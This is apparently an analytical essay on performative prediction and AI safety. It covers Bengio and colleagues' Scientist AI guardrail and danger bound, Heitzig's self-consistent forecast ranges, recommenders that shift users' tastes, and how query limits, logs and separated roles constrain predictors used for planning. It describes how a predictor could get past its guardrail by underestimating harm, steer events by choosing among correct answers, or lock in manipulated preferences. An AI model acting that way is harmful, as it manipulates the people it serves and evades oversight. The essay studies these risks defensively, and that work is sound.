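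Consequence invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would also be consequence-invariant. A real predictor also doesn't have to satisfy the property during training, when some of its errors will favour one future over another by accident. Bengio and colleagues instead require the training process to treat relabelled predictors alike. They concede that this is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and have not fully worked out how it relates to the simpler ban on signals from deployment.

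None of this stops a forecast from influencing people, and the student is still more likely to finish if the platform tells her 0.75.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to produce a predictor that causes serious harm. In their setup, the developer specifies a harmful event H. Before each release, a guardrail uses Q to estimate the probability P of H if the forecast is released and if nothing is released. It withholds the forecast if release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(P/(1 − P)), by α or more.

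In the strongly reacting class, ordinary retraining led the platform to a forecast of 0.5, which raised the chance of dropping out from 0.30 to 0.50, an increase of 0.85 in log-odds. If H were dropping out and α were 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the forecast.

The guardrail depends on Q's own estimates, so a predictor that underestimated harm could get past it. A predictor counts as dangerous if all its guarded releases together would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, according to the exact posterior. The main theorem is that, at every step of training,

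P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined using loss bands, which are groups of predictors with about the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band were dangerous before training, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

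The proof is simple arithmetic. Training can raise the dangerous share within each band to at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over bands can't exceed that product either. If the product is 1 or more, the theorem rules out nothing. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on both factors being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove.

They argue that R_shell is small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one predictor in a hundred made each mistake, independently of the others, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

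This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the number depends almost entirely on it. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might make the same mistake with every user, and then the share could be closer to one in a hundred.

The case for a small C_bad is that training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident. But training might still favour them indirectly if it favours models that search because search helps with other tasks. Bengio and colleagues propose looking for correlations of this kind among equally accurate predictors, and also looking for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

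The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data don't reveal. The safety case further assumes that the guardrail would work if Q matched the posterior exactly, but checking one release at a time doesn't guarantee even that. Suppose that each of 100 releases raises the log-odds of H by 0.05 and that the effects add up. Every release passes a guardrail set at 0.1, but together they raise the probability of H from 1% to 60%.

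A forecast can also be harmful without containing any error, as the self-fulfilling forecast of a bank run shows. The rarity of coordinated errors doesn't protect against such a forecast. Only the guardrail could stop it, and only if someone had included bank runs in H.

### Asking about a world without readers, then checking

The programme's 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, instead proposes asking what would happen if the system's answer had no effect on the world. A second instance of the system then judges whether showing people the answer would cause harm or break ethical rules, for example by swaying an election. It can block the answer but not change it. According to Heitzig, *The Scientist AI: Safe by design, by not desiring* (Fornasiere and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the research organisation LawZero, also recommends counterfactual questions.

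The 2025 design would forecast 0.70 for the student. The second instance would find no harm in telling her, since hearing the forecast makes her more likely to finish, but that same effect would make the forecast too low. The 2026 design can predict her reaction to any number the platform might release, and it keeps the 2025 check as the guardrail.

Withholding a forecast removes its influence only if people learn nothing from the silence. Depositors who knew that the newspaper held back forecasts likely to cause a bank run would have good reason to worry when no forecast appeared. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis. The newspaper could make its silence less revealing by also withholding some harmless forecasts at random.

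### Someone still has to choose

Q can predict the result of every forecast the platform might release, but the platform has to release one. In the 2026 design this is the job of the scaffold, the ordinary program around Q. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

which is the fixed-point condition again. For the student, the only solution is 0.75. The student who gives up when her odds look worse than even has two, 0.2 and 0.9, and the bank has three.

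The 2025 paper warned that a hidden agent could steer events by choosing among several equally correct answers, so it required each question to have only one. The 2026 design meets that requirement inside Q by putting the forecast into the question, but the scaffold must still choose among several answers. Bengio and colleagues require it to do so by explicit rules that people can audit. One rule they accept is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of H.

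If H is dropping out, this rule gives the discouraged student a forecast of 0.9, and she will probably finish. It gives the bank's depositors a forecast of 0.1. Most people would welcome both results. But the program has compared how people would respond to each forecast and released the one it was instructed to prefer, so this is no longer prediction-only use. The accuracy-seeking forecaster would also have given the student 0.9, but under this rule somebody wrote the preference down and can be asked to defend it.

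Harm is often harder to agree on. Suppose a trusted forecast of house prices would come true whether it predicted a rise or a fall. Falling prices harm owners, and rising prices harm people who hope to buy. A scaffold that minimises harm has to favour one group over the other, and any mistakes in Q's harm estimates will also affect its choice.

A rule that looks neutral and never mentions harm can be just as consequential. When no self-consistent forecast exists, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold release the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and its predicted result. The counsellor, for example, phones every student with a forecast below 0.5, which raises their chance of finishing from 0.2 to 0.9. A forecast of 0.499 would lead to a call and leave a gap of 0.401, while a forecast of 0.5 would lead to no call and leave a gap of 0.3. The scaffold therefore releases 0.5, the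 counsellor doesn't phone, and the student probably drops out.

### The next dataset

The ban on signals from deployment applies within a training run. Once people have reacted to a forecast, their behaviour can enter the larger dataset used for the next run. Bengio and colleagues allow this, on the grounds that the old predictor gets no reward for changing the new one's data.

As with the hospital's follow-ups, whether the new data are misleading depends partly on what the platform records. If it records that 75% of students finished but not that it had told them 0.75, it will lose the no-forecast estimate of 0.70.

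Good records don't help when a forecast changes who appears in the data. Suppose Q predicts, from little evidence, that students over 60 rarely finish, and the platform stops admitting them. The next dataset will contain no new students over 60 whose results could correct the prediction. The forecast has helped to preserve itself, even though no training run rewarded this result.

Even if each training run satisfied the ban, a company could still select for influence over outcomes by keeping only the designs whose forecasts had come true. To prevent this, it would have to compare designs on a holdout set.

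### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig's 2026 preprint, also theoretical, addresses the choice that Bengio and colleagues leave to the scaffold. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, such as all those between 0.70 and 0.75. A rule fixed in advance determines the set, so the choice isn't left to the oracle.

Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle reports the set C. If C contains a single number p, f(C) is the ordinary reaction r(p). If C is empty, the oracle has reported nothing, and f(∅) is the baseline, which is 0.70 for the student.

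Requiring that f(C) lie in C ensures that the report comes true, but it does not determine which set the oracle should report. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both self-consistent for an event, the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet the requirement, and the oracle would again have to choose. The range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but is useless as a forecast.

Heitzig therefore also considers readers who narrow the report down. Someone told "between 0.70 and 0.75" may settle on 0.72 and act on that. He calls a set strongly self-consistent if

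C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side is the set of probabilities that result when readers act on any part of the reported set C. C must contain all of these probabilities and no others. The empty set is a subset of every set, so C always includes the baseline, the probability that results when readers take nothing from the report.

Many sets may satisfy this equation, but one is always contained in all the others. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to operations on sets that never give a smaller output for a larger input. Collecting the results of all narrower readings is such an operation, since a larger set can be narrowed in more ways. The oracle reports the smallest solution, which Heitzig calls the least fixed point. If the forecast has no effect on the event, that solution is the ordinary probability.

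The theorem does not require continuity, so an answer exists even for the counsellor's students, for whom no single forecast is self-consistent. If nobody phones when there is no forecast, the baseline is 0.2. Acting on 0.2 leads to a call and a result of 0.9, so the smallest range that holds is 0.2 to 0.9. This range is too wide to use as a forecast, but it correctly shows that the outcome depends on what the counsellor does.

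### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The smallest set can consist of separate points, so Heitzig also studies a version in which the oracle may report only unbroken ranges. He proves that the answer in this version has a simple form under two conditions.

1. The reaction to single forecasts is continuous, and a higher forecast never makes the event less likely.
2. The reaction to a range lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the individual forecasts in it. He calls this "no overshoot".

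The range then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. For the student, that gives

0.70 to 0.75.

After she hears this range, her chance is between r(0.70) and r(0.75), or 0.74 to 0.75. The lower part of the range applies only if she disregards the message. An oracle that reported the range would be correct whether or not she believed it, while the single forecast of 0.75 is correct only if she believes it.

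The conditions exclude many real reactions. A hospital warning can prompt a nurse to visit, so a higher forecast makes the event less likely, which breaks the first condition. The second fails if people dislike uncertainty itself. For example, investors might put up money if the forecast is 40% or 60% but refuse if it is "40 to 60%". An answer still exists in such cases, but it need not run from a baseline to an equilibrium.

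The forecast's influence can still be harmful under this rule. In the strongly reacting class, 70% of students finish without a forecast and repeated correction leads to a forecast of 0.5, so the oracle reports a range of 0.50 to 0.70. If there is no overshoot, between 50% and 65% of the students who hear this range will finish. The rule therefore lowers completion by at least five percentage points, even though no system chose that result.

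### A start-up with three futures

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Investors also see the answer, and how much they invest depends on it. Without a forecast, her chance is 0.4. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would match her actual chance once it was given, but 0.8 is unstable because repeatedly correcting a forecast just below it leads to 0.1, and repeatedly correcting one just above it leads to 0.9.

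For a range with midpoint m and width w, he supposes that

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) r(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Investors react to the midpoint of the range, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result back towards the baseline of 0.4. This pull breaks the no-overshoot condition, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the same procedure still gives a range of 0.1 to 0.4. It starts at 0.4, falls to 0.31 and continues down to the fixed point at 0.1, without reaching 0.8 or 0.9.

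Heitzig also offers an even-handed rule, which reports the smallest strongly self-consistent set containing the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. For the start-up, that set is 0.1 to 0.9. His formula gives the founder's chance after each possible report.

| Report | Chance of success after release |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 (smallest range) | 0.22 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (even-handed range) | 0.41 |
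| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |

Reporting the smallest range nearly halves her chance compared with reporting nothing. The even-handed range leaves it almost unchanged, mainly because it gives investors very little information. A scaffold that counted failure as harm would report 0.9 and give her the best chance in the table, but it would also draw investors into a company they would not otherwise have backed.

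### The choices a fixed rule leaves

Both of Heitzig's rules determine which answer the oracle gives, but the founder's prospects are almost twice as good under one as under the other. Whoever picks the rule therefore decides which prospects she gets. Heitzig acknowledges that this is a real modelling choice and leaves open which rule is better. An explicit rule is still better than a choice hidden in a trained network, because people can debate the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. That advantage disappears if a developer can switch rules after seeing the answers.

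The baseline matters just as much. Suppose investors react to single forecasts as before, with no overshoot. A baseline of 0.79 would give a range of 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 would give 0.81 to 0.90. An error of 0.02 in estimating what happens without a forecast could turn an encouraging report into an alarming one.

The baseline also depends partly on what "no forecast" means. Her chance if she never consults the oracle may differ from her chance if investors know she asked and got no answer. A developer has to choose between these definitions, just as a hospital using a counterfactual oracle has to decide what doctors do when a forecast is missing.

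The outcome then depends on how readers interpret the range. If investors treat 0.1 to 0.4 as 0.4, the start-up succeeds with probability 0.31. If they use the midpoint, the probability is 0.18, and if they use the lower end, it is 0.10. All three results lie within the reported range, so strong self-consistency works well here. But the discretion that Heitzig takes away from the oracle passes to whoever summarizes the report. A journalist who writes "as little as 10%" can cut the start-up's chance by two-thirds compared with one who writes "up to 40%".

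Finally, the calculation needs reactions to reports that nobody has released. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible ranges, and only the reaction to the released one can be observed. Under the two conditions, the oracle needs only the reactions to the single forecasts it passes through on the way to the equilibrium. Heitzig suggests that a network could predict these reactions and be scored only on released reports, with no training signal passing through the search for the answer. This avoids giving the network an incentive to steer, but it doesn't ensure that the network's predictions are accurate for reports that were never released.

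Errors in those estimates also produce larger errors in the calculated fixed point. If the estimated reaction is too high by e near a fixed point where the reaction has slope s, the fixed point shifts by about e/(1 − s). An error of one percentage point moves the student's fixed point by 1.25 points. The same error moves the start-up's fixed point at 0.1, where the slope is about 0.49, by about two points, and the one at 0.9, where the slope is about 0.79, by nearly five.

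A developer could reduce the errors by releasing reports at random and recording what happens, as in the experiments on film and joke ratings. For start-ups, that would mean telling some founders and their investors that the chance of success was 0.1 in order to find out how many of the companies failed.

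## Human models used to infer preferences, and the loop through the system that acts on them

Scoring rules, counterfactual oracles and self-consistent ranges all apply to forecasts that people may read. A developer could instead build a human model whose output nobody reads. In this inference-only design, the model observes what people do, allows for their mistakes, estimates what they want and passes the estimate to another system, such as a video recommender, which acts on it. For example, the model might give less weight to hurried purchases before a shop's software decides what to stock.

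### Why the design seems safe

The argument that this protects people from manipulation has four premises.

1. A human model can influence people only through its outputs.
2. Its only output here is an estimate of what someone wants, which no person reads.
3. An estimate that no person reads does not change what anyone does.
4. Training rewards the model only for fitting recorded behaviour, so it gains nothing by changing people.

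The third premise is false. A recommender turns the estimate into a screen of videos, and people mostly choose from what is on the screen. A bank similarly turns a risk score into the interest rate it offers an applicant. The fourth premise may still be true, in which case the human model has no incentive to influence people but still influences them. People's choices then become the data for the model's next estimate.

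### A loop with long and short videos

Suppose that when a share q of the videos on a woman's screen are long, long videos make up a share

0.3 + 0.5q

of the ones she picks. The service starts with an even screen, half long and half short, and she picks long videos 55% of the time. The human model takes this as her preference, so the recommender shows her 55% long videos. She then picks 57.5%, the recommender shows her that share, and she picks 58.75%. Each round halves the remaining distance to 60%, where the loop settles, as retraining does whenever the slope is below 1.

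The estimate now looks perfect, because 60% of the videos the service shows her are long and 60% of the videos she picks are long. But five of those percentage points come from what the recommender showed her.

A model that knows the effect of exposure can subtract it and estimate what she would pick from an even screen:

estimate = picks − 0.5(q − 0.5).

When 55% of the videos on the screen are long and she picks long ones 57.5% of the time, the model subtracts 2.5 points and gets 55% again. Its estimate stays at 55% in every later round.

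The recommender still influences her, because she picks 57.5% long videos instead of the 55% she would pick from an even screen. The correction stops the estimate from drifting, but the only way to remove the influence is to keep showing an even screen, which means ignoring the estimate.

The developer also chose the even screen as the baseline. If a fifth of the service's catalogue were long videos and the developer instead treated a random sample of the catalogue as neutral, the same woman's corrected preference would be 40%.

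### What the records cannot reveal

The correction depends on knowing that the slope is 0.5. A developer who believed it was 0.3 would subtract too little, and the estimate would settle at about 56%. Once the uncorrected loop has settled, the developer can't work out the slope from the records, because they show only that the screen was 60% long videos and that she picked long videos 60% of the time. A woman who always picks 60% whatever is on the screen would produce the same figures, so more records of the same kind would not help.

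In simulated tests of recommenders, *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) found that changing how often items appear, or which other items appear beside them, can change the preferences a model infers. A common remedy calculates the chance of a click by multiplying the chance that the service shows an item by the chance that the item is relevant. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) points out that this assumes relevance doesn't depend on exposure once the model accounts for known features. This assumption is rarely true and often can't be checked.

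*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) instead reweights the records to estimate how people would respond if the service chose their recommendations independently of their history. With this kind of weighting, a video that had a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times. The method needs every item to have some chance of appearing, because reweighting can't replace missing records. The service therefore has to keep showing people some items it predicts they won't want.

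Even then, the data may fit more than one account of a person's preferences. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) proves that two models can predict exactly the same choices but divide the person's preferences differently into a stable part and a part that depends on circumstances. It calls this "preference entanglement". However large the dataset, telling the two models apart requires further assumptions about how preferences work.

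### When the taste itself has changed

Suppose the service has two users, Mia and Leo, who have made identical choices so far. What the screen shows affects what Mia picks at that moment but has no lasting effect on her. Each time the share of long videos on Leo's screen rose, his taste for them rose by half as much, and the increase has lasted.

| | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Long videos picked as the screen goes from 50% to 60% long | 55%, rising to 60% | 55%, rising to 60% |
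| Long videos picked if the screen returns to 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Corrected estimate of the preference | 55% | 55% |

The correction is right for Mia but five points too low for Leo, because it treats a taste he now has as a side effect of what his screen showed him. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes corrections for exposure as a way to recover users' "true preference". For Leo, that phrase could mean the taste he started with or the one he has now.

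The service could tell them apart by showing both an even screen again and watching what they pick. The answer may depend on how long it watches, since a taste that fades over months looks permanent in a one-week test. Even a clear result would not settle whether the service should cater to a taste it created.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, worked out what happens if everyone is somewhat like Leo. They represent a person's taste and each item as arrows of equal length. The smaller the angle between the arrows, the more the person likes the item. After someone watches an item v, their taste a moves to

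a + η(a·v)v,

rescaled to its original length. Here a·v measures how much they like the item, from −1 to 1, and η is how impressionable they are. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

If a recommender keeps showing the same item, each viewing divides the tangent of the angle by 1 + η. With an η of 0.1, a person's liking for the item rises from 0.5 to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. A recommender can therefore get high ratings by repeatedly showing almost anything the person mildly likes, so high ratings are weak evidence that it inferred the person's original preferences correctly.

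Dean and Morgenstern also show how to keep tastes roughly where they began. Always showing the closest available item fails, because the person's taste drifts to that item. Choosing at random from a suitable mix works better, since the pulls of different items can cancel out. The proof requires a varied enough catalogue and people who become less impressionable over time.

The service also has to know a person's original taste, although every item it shows to learn that taste changes it. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which the service can work out the original taste from people's reactions. But the calculation relies on their assumed rule for how tastes change, and the service doesn't know how Mia's and Leo's tastes change. Boredom would also break the assumed rule, because it turns people away from things they have seen too often.

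### Predicting the shift before deployment

A human model could help by predicting how a recommender would change people's tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The network estimated each user's next preferences, and the researchers used it to simulate how those preferences would develop under recommenders nobody had deployed.

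A recommender trained for long-term engagement drew the simulated users' tastes towards one spot. A recommender optimised only for the next choice did the same less strongly, so removing the incentive to plan ahead did not stop the influence. The researchers then penalised recommenders for moving tastes away from where they would have gone under random recommendations. These recommenders moved tastes less and still kept users engaged.

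The researchers could check these estimates because they had programmed the users. Nobody has a record of real people's true preferences to compare the estimates with, and the method depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Using the penalty also goes beyond prediction, because the developer picks a recommender for its predicted effect on people, even if the desired effect is to leave their tastes unchanged.

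### Accurate preferences can still be the wrong target

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume that the system knows perfectly what everyone's preferences are and how they change. In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates seeing them at −100, but he would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist.

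A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step. An inference-only design can avoid this by learning what Bob wants at the start and continuing to act on those preferences. But if the human model first infers Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the acting system will keep him one. If he later changes his mind, the system will try to reverse the change.

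Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences may not help, because by then he says he wants to stay as he is. The video service has a similar problem at 60%, where each new observation confirms the estimate that produced it.

An assistant that acts on someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He finds that he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it is still acting on his original ambition.

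The 2024 paper compares eight objectives for such a system. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. The most cautious one allows an action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would find the result at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case rules out everything but inaction. The cases were invented to make each objective fail, so they aren't evidence of how often it would fail in practice. They do show that even a perfect human model wouldn't determine which version of Bob the system should serve.

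### Changing people and learning from them

Acting on inferred preferences also weakens the evidence for the next inference. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how much worse a model can do on a whole population than on the sample it learned from when people react to its predictions. These limits become weaker as m/n grows, where n is the number of people in the sample and m is the number whose data change in response.

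They illustrate this with German employment records. Job centres often predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to those at highest risk, which can make the prediction false. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one change in their records within 14 days. For a model refitted to the changed records, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that average log loss is at most about 0.3 higher on the population than on the sample. About 0.29 of that comes from the 3% of records that changed.

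This is a loose guarantee, since forecasting 50% for everyone gives a log loss of only 0.69. The main term in the researchers' formula grows with the square root of m/n, so it would rise to about 0.58 if the changed share were 12%. They present the calculation as an illustration, because applying the theory properly would require records of past predictions. Some of the 1,816 changes were probably unrelated to any forecast.

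In a second exercise, with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated training between 1% and 50% of them and assumed that everyone trained found work. The guarantee, which covers the worst case, weakened as more people received training. The model's real errors may not have grown at the same rate. Still, a job centre that helps more people can be less sure that its model will work elsewhere.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend that developers keep using the model they fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee, and use later records to estimate how many people react. The video service could similarly keep its estimate from the even screen and use later records to measure the effect of exposure. This would not distinguish Mia from Leo, because their records changed by the same amount.

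### Planning by repeated questions

A human model that only answers questions can also be used to steer people if someone asks it enough questions. Suppose the course platform could send a student one of three messages. An employee asks the model how likely the student is to finish the course after each one. The model gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.78, so the employee sends the third message.

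The model made three honest predictions without searching for anything, and the employee did not know which message would work. Together they planned by listing the possible actions, predicting the result of each and taking the best, and a few lines of code could do the employee's part.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes the same step with a model that predicts what cameras will show. If people always took the action whose predicted footage looked happiest, they could end up in a world where everyone merely looks happy on camera. The platform runs a similar risk if its model predicts completion records, because the best-scoring message might be one that frightens the student into clicking through the course without learning anything. Hubinger and his co-authors stress that planning is only one way to use a predictor.

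Whether a human model is used only to predict depends on the whole system, including the people and software that query the model, so a developer can't certify it by inspecting the model alone. The predictive network in the CSIRO experiment would have passed such an inspection.

An employee who asks the model about more messages can steer the student more. Suppose the student's chance of finishing depends on which message she gets, and across the available messages it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the model predicts each chance perfectly, picking the best of three messages raises her chance to about 0.757 on average, and picking the best of a thousand raises it to about 0.805. If instead the messages all work equally well and the spread in forecasts comes from the model's errors, the employee sees the same high forecasts, but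 the student's chance stays at 0.74.

Planning can also happen slowly, over a series of deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that performative prediction is a special case of a decision process in which the action is to deploy a model and the reward depends on the model's loss. A team that tries several models on the public and keeps the one with the best results is therefore planning. If the team knows people's reactions well enough to simulate them, it can do the whole search before it deploys a model to the public.

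### Limits, logs and separate roles

The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of questions. In the messages example, allowing three questions instead of a thousand reduces the gain from steering from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.7. The first few questions matter most, so even this cap leaves about a quarter of the gain. Several employees could also get around the cap by pooling their questions.

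A stricter rule that banned questions about how people respond to a particular action would stop a doctor from comparing how a patient would respond to two reminders, and a platform from allowing for its own effect in its forecast. An inference-only model also needs to know how people respond, because it uses the formula 0.3 + 0.5q to subtract the effect of exposure. Anyone with that formula can work out that showing the woman 80% long videos will make her pick 70% long videos.

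Logging lets users keep asking the same questions but makes planning easier to detect. The log would have to record each question, the alternatives the user asked about and the action that followed. Someone who ignored the forecasts would choose the message with the best forecast out of three about a third of the time, so choosing it in 14 of 20 cases would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. That would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove that the user relied on the forecasts, since an experienced teacher might choose the same messages without them. Logs also reveal the planning only after the messages have gone out, and they don't cover anyone who runs a private copy of the model. They take time to review, and they create a detailed file of predictions about named people that someone could misuse.

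Separating the roles means one team runs the human model, another runs the acting system, and only a narrow estimate passes between them. The video recommender might get one number per person each month, with no way to query the human model about the effects of showing something else. This prevents it from planning through repeated queries, but also from checking in advance whether a new screen would harm someone. A month-old estimate will also be out of date for anyone whose tastes change quickly.

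The separation also fails if the acting system can learn people's reactions on its own. If the service earns more from long videos and the recommender adjusts the screen by trial and error, the recommender will learn, without using the human model, that showing the woman only long videos raises their share of her picks to 80%. To prevent this, the service would have to make the recommender follow a fixed rule, such as showing the estimated share, without learning from her picks. The service would then lose legitimate improvements from the same feedback, such as detecting that she abandons most of the long videos she starts.
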